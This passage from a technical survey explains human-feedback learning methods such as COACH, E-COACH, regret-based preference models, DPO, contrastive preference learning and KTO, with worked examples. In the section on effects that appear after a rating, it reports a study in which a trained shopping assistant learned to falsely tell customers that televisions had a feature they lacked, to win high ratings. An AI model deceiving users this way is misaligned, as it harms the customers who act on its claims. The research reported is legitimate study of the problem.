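These results show that COACH can learn quickly from camera input when the trainer knows how to use it. The only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, so the results provide little evidence of how other people would do. The robot also ran a variant of the update that adjusts its preference for each action directly instead of following the policy gradient, so the derivation above does not strictly cover it.

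### Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced COACH's simple policy with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the screen in the video game *Minecraft*. As in Deep TAMER, they trained part of the network in advance and had the agent keep learning from stored feedback. They stored the feedback in stretches of up to ten steps, each ending with a signal.

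Two of the researchers trained the agent to walk to a gold block and, in a separate task, to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH learned to reach the block about equally well. When patrolling, Deep TAMER stopped frequently and sometimes lost the behaviour permanently. Deep COACH also had lapses but nearly always recovered. The original COACH did badly on both tasks. The researchers ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second, and they leave tests with ordinary users to later work.

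Arumugam and colleagues noticed that the original COACH sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, whatever feedback it received. One possible reason is the update rule. If the dog steps back with probability 0.99, a scolding of −1 changes θ by only 0.01, and the dog hardly ever tries the alternative that the trainer could praise. Deep COACH prevents this by adding a term that keeps the probabilities of the actions close together. The agent always takes the most probable action, so a few signals are enough to change what it does.

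The trainers gave fewer signals as the agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign of policy-dependent feedback. But most of the signals were negative, and a trainer who always punished the same mistakes would also give fewer signals as those mistakes became rarer.

Under the advantage interpretation, stored feedback can become wrong as the agent's policy changes. A +5 for the second-best of three actions is correct while the agent takes the worst one, but the stored signal keeps pushing the agent towards the second-best action after it has learned the best. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how often the agent takes each action, but it does not change the stored signal. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that COACH's interpretation suits only methods that learn from the current policy's own behaviour.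 Their agent learns from stored experience, so they treat "good" and "bad" as advice that does not depend on the policy. A "good" action should have the highest action value in its state, and a "bad" action's value should be lower than the best alternative's by at least a set margin.

### Adding up feedback again

The basic COACH update ignores anything that happens after an action, so the trainer's feedback has to account for later consequences. A long eligibility trace lets later feedback count too, but the agent then needs to discount that feedback correctly. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH does not discount it correctly and can therefore settle on a poor policy.

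In their example, an agent chooses once between left and right. Going left earns a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH with a trace that never fades values left at 14, so it chooses left whatever γ is. A fading trace would fix this example, since λ = 0.5 would value left at 4 + 5 = 9, less than the 10 for right. But λ cannot make decisions late in an episode count for less than early ones, as a discounted return requires. This limitation matters when the same numbers in θ control behaviour in several states.

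Shah and colleagues propose a variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), which counts the steps, t, since the episode began. It sets λ to 1 and multiplies each signal by γᵗ:

θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × f × e

They prove that E-COACH converges under three types of feedback.

- If the trainer reports the immediate reward of each action, the signals that follow an action add up to its discounted return. E-COACH then makes the same average update as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.
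- If the trainer reports the advantage, the signals for later actions average zero, because V is the average of Q under the agent's own policy. Only the advantage of the action itself remains.
- If the trainer gives 1 for an action that matches the target policy and 0 for any other, an agent that always matches collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mismatch removes a term. The target policy therefore has the highest possible total.

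The convergence proof for rewards guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy could still improve. The result for policy feedback also assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the trainer's labels.

The proof for policy feedback has a more serious problem, because the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … requires the feedback to continue forever. For the dog, it stops at the house. From tile 3, going in earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back earns 0, stepping forward again earns 1, and repeating this forever is worth

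0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9 this is 4.74, so a dog that maximises the sum stays outside. It stays outside whenever γ is above about 0.62. The dog loses one term when it takes a wrong step, as in the proof, but it loses all the later terms if it goes in.

The proof works if the trainer keeps giving 1 after the dog is inside, or if the task restarts, as in Knox and Stone's second maze experiment. Giving −1 for wrong steps would also get this dog into the house, but would not work in every task. On Ho and colleagues' garden path, a dog could go up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden, back to where it started. If the trainer counts leaving the garden as correct, the dog gets +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1 for this loop. With γ = 0.9, repeating the loop forever is worth 4.09, compared with 3.44 for walking straight to the house.

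In MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, Q-learning failed in just this way when the trainer gave +1 for every correct action. In Shah and colleagues' grid world, however, both Q-learning and E-COACH did well under policy feedback. The results may differ because of the discount factor or what happens at the goal.

Exact advantage feedback does not create a loop, but a trainer who adds a small bonus to every signal can. Suppose the dog already walks straight in and the trainer adds a bonus c to each advantage. From tile 3, going in earns c. With γ = 0.9, stepping back has an advantage of −0.19, so stepping back and then walking in earns −0.19 + c + 0.9c + 0.81c, or −0.19 + 2.71c. Once c is above about 0.11, E-COACH pushes the dog towards turning back. On average, the bonus would not affect basic COACH, because it is the same for both actions.

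The length of the trace therefore involves much the same trade-off as the discount factor did for Knox and Stone's frogs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient, rather than as a replacement for the reward. This describes the basic version well, but an agent with a trace that never fades adds up its feedback, and so faces the problems of treating feedback as a reward.

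### What a trainer would have to know

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent and see its policy to report an advantage exactly. In practice, the trainer has to estimate the policy by watching the agent.

In the basic version of COACH, the trainer does not need to know V, because any amount that is the same for every action in a state cancels out on average. Only the differences between the action values have to be right, but these depend on what the agent will do next. On tile 2, with γ = 0.9, stepping forward is better than stepping back by 0.17 if the dog always walks in afterwards. If it always turns back at the door, the two steps are equally useless. A trainer who praises the step forward in the second case is assuming that the dog will behave better afterwards than it currently does.

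People can follow an agent's behaviour quite well in a small task. Ho and colleagues' programmed dog had only nine tiles to move on, and the trainer could see them all at once. Trainers rated the dog's ability after each day, and these ratings correlated at about 0.95 with how reliably it chose correct actions. Their ratings of its improvement since the previous day were much less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.44. This matters because trainers have to notice improvement in order to reward it.

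In a more varied task, people can misjudge an agent even when they see its old and new behaviour side by side. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round, the system switched to a ready-made policy that agreed better with the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies in action and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

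One group saw both policies on the board where they had just given corrections. When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, this group rejected it 42% of the time. Another group saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most, and rejected the worse policy 72.7% of the time. The first group were better at judging whether the agent had improved on the board they saw, so they erred in assuming that the improvement would carry over to other boards.

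Solomon and colleagues' participants named the right action instead of rating the agent's, and they compared whole policies, so the study is only indirect evidence about advantage feedback. But a COACH trainer also sees only the situations the agent encounters, and has to guess how it would behave in the rest. Deep COACH makes this harder because its agent always takes the most probable action, so the trainer sees consistent behaviour even when the policy gives every action nearly the same probability. An interface that showed trainers where the policy had changed most might improve their feedback, though Solomon and colleagues tested only whether such an interface helped people choose between policies.

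## Preferences between behaviours, and learning without a separate reward model

A trainer can watch two short clips of the agent and pick the better one, instead of rating single actions. Each clip, called a segment, is a run of consecutive states and actions. The designer still needs a feedback model, because the trainer's choice does not show what made one segment better.

### Two reasons to prefer a segment

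Most systems that learn from preferences assume that people have some reward function r in mind and tend to choose the segment with the higher sum of rewards:

P(first preferred) = σ(Σr over the first − Σr over the second)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.5 when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as the first segment pulls ahead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead choose the segment with the lower regret:

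P(first preferred) = σ(regret of the second − regret of the first)

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −Σ A\*(s, a)

The star marks values for an agent that acts optimally from then on. A\* is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. Unlike the advantage in COACH, it does not change as the agent learns.

Suppose the dog's path has four tiles, with tile 4 at the door. Each step loses the dog 1 point, except that stepping off tile 2, which is muddy, loses it 2. With γ = 1, V\* is −4 on tile 2, −2 on tile 3 and −1 on tile 4. The trainer compares two one-step segments that both end on tile 3. When the outcome of each step is certain, the regret of a step is V\* at the start minus the sum of the reward and V\* at the end.

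| Step | Reward | V\* at start | V\* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from tile 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Back from tile 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Under the reward-sum model, the trainer prefers the step back with probability 0.73, because it loses less reward. Under the regret model, the trainer prefers the step forward with probability 0.88, because it was the best thing to do from a bad position. Knox and colleagues give a similar example with two cars. One is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, and the other escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the second has lost any reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer it.

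The two models also differ when luck is involved. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has a high sum of rewards but made a poor decision, and the regret model scores the decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two models give the same predictions when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a task without chance events.

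### Evidence from a delivery task

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

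Each model's score is its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people gave. Random guessing scores 0.69, the reward-sum model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. Neither model is close to perfect, but some of the loss is unavoidable. People could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can score below 0.69 on such an answer.

A second test compared only pairs whose reward sums differed by the same amount. People still tended to favour the segment that did more to improve the van's position, with a correlation of at least 0.3. When the researchers fitted reward functions to samples of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

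The researchers taught participants the reward function, so the study shows how people judge behaviour by a goal they have been given. It used only one task, in a grid world. However, the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to see from most cells, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) responds to this result by simulating preferences between whole runs of a task, because choosing between segments by their reward sums does not match human judgements. However, a preference between two long runs gives little indication of which actions mattered.

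### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people choose by regret, it is puzzling that systems built on the reward-sum model have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the same form:

P(first preferred) = σ(Σg over the first − Σg over the second)

The learning algorithm fits the function g that best predicts people's choices. Designers have called the result a reward function because they assumed the reward-sum model. If people choose by regret instead, the same algorithm learns an approximation of A\* from the same data.

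The agent could then simply take the action with the highest g in each state, as a TAMER agent does with its predictions. The usual procedure instead treats g as a reward and maximises its sum. This does no harm if g equals A\* exactly. The best action in every state then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the highest possible total is 0, and the agent gets it only by always choosing the best actions. The discount factor makes no difference. In a task without chance events,

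A\*(s, a) = r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

which is the original reward plus the bonus that Ng and colleagues proved harmless, with V\* as the potential. The agent can even learn faster from this reward than from the original, because the immediate score already shows which action is best.

But g will not be exact. When all segments have the same length, adding a constant to g at every step adds the same amount to both sums, so the constant cannot be learned from preferences. For the dog, A\* is 0 for stepping forward and −2 for stepping back from the door. If g is 1.5 too high everywhere, these scores become +1.5 and −0.5, and g predicts every preference as well as before. But stepping back from the door and forward again is now a positive reward cycle, which adds 1 to the sum each time. A dog that maximises the sum with γ = 1 will repeat this cycle and never go in, while one that takes the highest-scoring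 action on each tile will walk straight in.

Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of g in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds, with simulated preferences based on regret. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which use would do better from whether the total reward of the agent's most rewarding loop was positive or negative. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always tries to finish, even when it would do better to carry on.

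A partial remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, where every further step earns 0. This gives the learned scores a fixed reference point. It brought the scores of the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way.

Knox and colleagues also apply their explanation to chatbots. Developers have usually trained a model to give the reply with the highest immediate score, as if γ were 0, although a conversation has many turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the effects on later turns should count too, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for those effects.

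### How the reward cancels out

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model from the training of language models altogether. In their method, known as DPO, the state is a prompt, x, and the action is a whole answer, y. They began with the usual objective of RLHF, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

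over the answers that the model π gives. The reference model, π_ref, is the language model before this stage of training. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were under the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The solution is to multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

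Z(x) is the sum of the products π_ref × e^(r/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log [π(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]. That average is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when π and π_r are identical, so the best policy is π_r.

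Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. Fortunately, the reward-sum model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(β log [π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

The reward no longer appears. DPO puts the model it is training in place of π_r and adjusts it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss for that pair is

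−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely. Like COACH, DPO changes the policy in the direction ∇π / π. COACH scales this change by the trainer's number, while DPO scales it by β times the probability of the wrong choice, computed from the model's own scores. Updates therefore shrink as the model learns the preference.

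Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and 80% of people prefer the first. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference is also 0.8, which requires the difference inside σ to be log 4. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the odds become 4¹⁰ (more than a million) to 1, and the model almost never gives the answer that a fifth of people preferred. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model would give the same result, so the cause is the objective that the two methods share, not DPO's shortcut.

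The original experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In a test of summarising online posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

The derivation assumes that the trained model can give each answer whatever probability the formula requires. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where it can't. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single adjustable number, θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making the first answer more likely therefore makes the second, which is the best, less likely. The data contained 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and 5 for each of the other two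 pairs. DPO raised the first answer's probability to 0.47 and cut the best answer's from a third to 0.21, so the average reward fell from 1 to 0.895. Maximising the true reward would have moved θ the other way. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO improved the average reward, so the outcome can depend on which answers people compared as well as on what they preferred. The paper's own variant, AuxDPO, kept the answers in the right order even with the uneven data.

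### From single answers to sequences of actions

DPO treats an answer as one action, but a segment of a robot's behaviour contains many. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a similar shortcut for sequences by starting from the regret model. They assume that the agent's objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour, with a weight of α. Under this objective, a known result links the best policy to its advantages:

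A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

The algorithm can therefore replace the advantages in the regret model with the logarithms of the policy's own probabilities:

P(first preferred) = σ(α Σγᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the first − α Σγᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the second)

It then adjusts the policy to fit people's choices, without learning a reward model or action values and without using reinforcement learning. If the dog steps forward with probability 0.9 on tiles 2 and 4, and α is 1, the predicted probability that the trainer prefers the step forward from tile 2 to the step back from the door is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9. DPO is the special case in which segments are one action long and start in the same state, with an added reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method and adds a reference policy for longer segments too.

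This also removes the constant that caused trouble when designers used A\* as a reward. The probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the algorithm cannot raise all their logarithms by the same amount. But many policies can fit a limited set of preferences equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged, so Hejna and colleagues added a term that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

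They tested the method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a computer program supplying the preferences. The method beat the others that used the same data on five of the six tasks when each segment appeared in only one comparison and the agent received object positions directly. When learning from images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as a method with a separate reward model and had less than a quarter of the parameters.

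On four datasets of human preferences, with 100 or 500 choices each, contrastive preference learning was clearly best on one, about level with the best on another, and behind on the other two. On the dataset where it did worst, it scored 48, compared with 77 for the leading method. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in that dataset did not follow the regret model, because one person produced them by applying rules decided in advance.

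### Thumbs up and thumbs down

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a chatbot's user usually sees only one and may rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the simplest form of evaluative feedback. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for these unpaired labels. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

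KTO scores an answer by how much more likely it has become in training:

r̂(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It then compares this score with a reference point, z₀, the average score of the answers that the model now gives. Training maximises

σ(β(r̂ − z₀)) for an answer labelled good

σ(β(z₀ − r̂)) for an answer labelled bad

with weights that can compensate if one label is much more common. Finding z₀ exactly would take too long, so the algorithm estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

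If we treat r̂ as the reward for a task with a single action, z₀ is the state value V, and r̂ − z₀ is the answer's advantage over the model's current behaviour. A thumbs-up means the same thing however good the model has become, so the label itself is not an advantage. KTO therefore combines a fixed label, as in Advise, with a baseline that changes as the model learns.

Unpaired labels can also carry information that preferences leave out. If both answers to a prompt are terrible, a preference shows only which one is less bad, while a thumbs down on each shows that the model should give neither.

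In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. On a set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. Most of the labels in these tests came from existing preference pairs rather than a thumbs button. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad, so "good" meant only that an answer had beaten its alternative. To check whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs, they also trained a model on one answer per prompt, which left 72% less data. Its answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO with all the data, though the margins of error overlap.

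An even simpler method, which gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every other answer −1, matched DPO on all but the largest model. KTO largely ignores examples whose scores are already far from z₀. This protects the model from mislabelled answers but may keep it from learning rare or difficult ones.

### Preferences about an imperfect agent

Contrastive preference learning scores each action as though the agent would behave perfectly afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that this is not really regret, which should depend on what the agent will actually do. They define the regret of an action taken by an agent with policy π as

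V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

where Q^π is the action value if the agent carries on as it usually does.

This can change the comparison between the dog's two steps. Suppose the dog that steps forward from tile 2 turns back at the door half the time. Its expected return from tile 3 is −4, compared with −2 for a perfect dog, so the regret of its step forward is 2 instead of 0. If the dog that steps back from the door will walk straight in afterwards, the regret of its step back is also 2. A trainer who judged by this kind of regret would have no preference, whereas contrastive preference learning would treat the step forward as clearly better.

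A learning algorithm that ignores where the segments came from may blame such differences on chance events in the environment. Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with the policy that produced it. They prove that, with a bonus for varied behaviour, negative regret equals

α [log π\*(a | s) − D(π, π\*)]

Here D adds up how far the agent's policy differs from the best one in the states the agent goes on to visit, with later states given less weight. Contrastive preference learning has only the first term. In practice, the algorithm estimates D from the next few steps of the same segment.

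Cho and colleagues tested this on the same six robot-arm tasks, using a mixture of behaviour from one policy that succeeded 20% of the time and another that succeeded 50%. With one comparison per segment, their method beat contrastive preference learning on all six tasks, by as much as 83.8% to 18.0%. It beat a method with a separate reward model on three. When the policy behind a segment was unknown, the algorithm could treat the agent as always taking the actions in the segment. This reduced performance only slightly when all the data came from one policy, but much more with the mixture. A program produced all the preferences from its own estimates of regret, so the results show that the method works if people judge this way, but they don't show whether people do.

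In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to chains of reasoning. They argue that someone judging a half-finished solution imagines how it will continue and what the model could have written instead. They cite psychological research on how people simulate outcomes and compare alternatives, and report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences.

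Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, doubt that people can judge regret, because a person may not know the best policy and so cannot measure how far an agent falls short of it. They assume instead that people add up the rewards in a segment and estimate how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. This explains why people prefer an agent that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, but it does not account for how good the starting position was. If the same dog takes both steps, each leaves it on tile 3 with the same prospects, so this model favours the higher-reward step back from the door, just as the reward-sum model does. The delivery study does not directly rule out this model, because its correlation combined the values of the start and the end.

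### The reward function that remains

DPO's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model" because the trained model and its reference model together define a score for any answer y to a prompt x, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The derivation shows that this score differs from the reward only by a constant for each prompt, so the scores can be used to rank answers to the same prompt but not to compare answers to different prompts.

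*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses this implicit reward to select training examples, and *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how to divide it among an answer's tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. However, according to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), implicit reward models often generalise worse than separate, explicit ones.

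DPO has no separate reward model, but its derivation still assumes that people choose answers according to a hidden reward function. If that assumption is wrong, skipping the reward model does not correct it. Contrastive preference learning has the same limitation, because its regret model defines the best policy by a hidden reward. SP3O also assumes a hidden reward, but does not express it in terms of the policy. Instead, several evaluators compare each pair of segments, and SP3O uses the share who prefer each one to estimate how much better one segment is than the other, then adjusts the policy accordingly.

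Hejna and colleagues prove that their method always learns the best policy for some reward function, however few preferences it is trained on. This would hold even if the preferences were random, so it cannot be evidence that the reward function is the one people had in mind. A simple list of right actions also implies a reward function, since a myopic agent that gets 1 for each action on the list and 0 for any other will follow the list exactly.

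## What the approach assumes about how human values are encoded

TAMER, Advise, COACH and the preference methods can each get an agent to behave as its feedback implies. Whether the agent then does what people value depends on a further argument, which researchers rarely write out:

1. People can recognise a good action when they see it.
2. Their judgement already includes the action's later effects.
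3. The agent can read their signals by one known rule.
4. A policy is an adequate record of what they value.
5. Their values exist before they give feedback, and the feedback does not make them.

A TAMER agent relies heavily on its trainer to foresee the effects of its actions, whereas a reward-maximising agent can learn without that foresight if the trainer is still there to respond when the effects occur.

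### Recognising a good action

People often feel that an action is wrong before thinking about its results, and sometimes even when the results are good. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people would flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Few would push someone in front of the trolley to stop it, although one person dies and five live in both cases. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) explains the difference by proposing that people attach value directly to actions, such as pushing someone, as well as to the outcomes they expect.

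Some of the evidence comes from pretend violence. When volunteers fired a fake gun at a person or hit a plastic doll against a table, their blood vessels narrowed, as usually happens when people feel aversion. They knew nobody would be hurt. The reaction was weaker in people who only watched the same actions, although they could have imagined an injury just as easily, so it seems to have come from performing the action.

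Cushman connects the two kinds of value with two families of reinforcement-learning algorithm. A model-based algorithm uses a map of where each action leads to compare outcomes. A model-free algorithm stores only a number for each action in each state, learned from past rewards, with no record of what those rewards were. Rats appear to use both. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food sometimes keeps pressing when it is too full to want any, but under other conditions it stops.

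This partly supports the use of evaluative feedback. Knox and Stone hoped that a trainer's quick judgement would already account for an action's long-run effects, and a stored action value is much like that. But the stored value is based on the effects that similar actions had in the past. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) likewise describes the model-free system as choosing actions by their history of reinforcement. A trainer's immediate reaction may therefore be a poor guide when a familiar action has new results, or when a robot does something no person would do.

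It is less clear how far moral judgements depend on such stored values. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports that people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to rely more on model-free learning when their choices could harm someone else. The correlation of 0.37 came from an exploratory analysis of 36 people, so the true relationship could be very weak.

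A trainer who judges an action bad is not necessarily mistaken about its outcome. Someone may believe that lying is wrong even when it does no harm. If that person responds "bad" to a lie, they are accurately reporting a value that a reward function based only on outcomes would leave out. But another trainer could press the same key because they wrongly expect the lie to cause harm, and would change their mind if it didn't.

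### Effects that appear after the rating

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. If the assistant admits this, the customer is disappointed. If it claims that two of them do, the customer is pleased and sincerely gives it a high rating, but discovers the problem only after the television arrives.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that learned to make this false claim. A larger model played the customers and compared the assistant's answers. The researchers also scored each customer's outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8. During training, satisfaction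 ratings rose steadily while the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing.

Liang and colleagues separate two estimates of how useful a conversation was:

foresight value = E[utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts]

The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic, but this cannot raise the hindsight value as long as the separate model ignores the conversation. Their method therefore simulates the purchase and what the customer finds out before collecting feedback. With this change, the score rose throughout training and ended above zero. The simulation need not be perfectly accurate, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said and so give the assistant no reason to mislead the customer.

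In an online study, real people also got better results and were more satisfied when the method was used. The method helped whether or not training used a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not solve the problem of early feedback.

However, the method still requires foresight, now from the simulator instead of the customer. A simulator can easily predict that a customer will discover a television lacks 8K. Liang and colleagues also tested advice on choosing courses, where a simulator can check whether a course has the features a student asked for. But it may not be clear for years whether the course was the right one, so a trainer who sees a short simulated future still has to guess what happens after it.

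Users of a real chatbot also approve of conversations that may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* examined feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The paper suggests that short-term preferences may be a poor basis for training, or that people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant. Researchers can't tell from a thumbs-up which explanation is right, but if the second one is, at least some of these users had not overlooked anything.

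### Every signal as a choice

A designer has to decide how feedback relates to what people want. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a general method that treats every kind of feedback as evidence about a hidden reward function, r. They model feedback as a choice from a set of options, C, in which the person tends to choose the option that leads to more reward.

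The set may be implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so their choice is informative even though nobody asked them a question. The designer also needs a grounding, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. Leaving the robot on corresponds to whatever it was about to do, and switching it off corresponds to standing still. The probability of choosing option c is then

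P(c) = e^(βr(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(βr(ψ(c′)))

where the sum is over all the options c′ in the set. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best. The agent starts with a range of possible reward functions and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each choice.

For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues do not take +1 and −1 as amounts of reward. Because people judge a robot against what they expected of it, +1 stands for what the robot did, and −1 for what the trainer expected it to do:

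P(+1) = σ(β[r(what it did) − r(what the trainer expected)])

Suppose the dog's trainer wants it in the house quickly, so each step loses it 1 point. The dog starts on tile 1, turns back once and gets in after five steps. With β = 1, the trainer gives +1 with probability 0.88 if they expected seven steps, and 0.12 if they expected three, the fewest possible. This fits the finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that a dog's past behaviour changes how people judge its next step.

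This view lets an agent combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. The agent can also learn from which kind of feedback the person chose to give. For example, if someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it verbally, that suggests something was seriously wrong.

However, the agent cannot observe what the trainer expected. If it assumes the trainer expected three steps when the trainer actually expected seven, then after enough praise for five-step walks it will conclude that turning back is better than going straight in. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

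An agent that learns a policy without a reward function has the same problem. TAMER, Advise, COACH and DPO each assume something about what the feedback means, and if that assumption is wrong, the agent learns the wrong policy directly rather than through a wrong reward function. No single assumption is likely to fit everyone, because people differ even in whether they judge the dog's step or the tile it lands on.

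### Why more data cannot supply the rule

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent can't learn how its trainer's signals relate to the trainer's values from the trainer's behaviour alone, however much of it the agent sees.

They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The agent observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work backwards to R. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. At least three explanations fit whatever a person does:

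- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions in π, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than π. Each of the three above needs little more than π and a short instruction, so all three are among the simplest possible.

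Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation of a person's behavior from its opposite. A person with reward function R and planner p would behave identically to someone who wants −R but whose planner reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p. Describing the second person takes only a few more words, to add the two sign reversals.

The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen explanation a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias, and that views of what is rational differ between cultures and within the same person from day to day.

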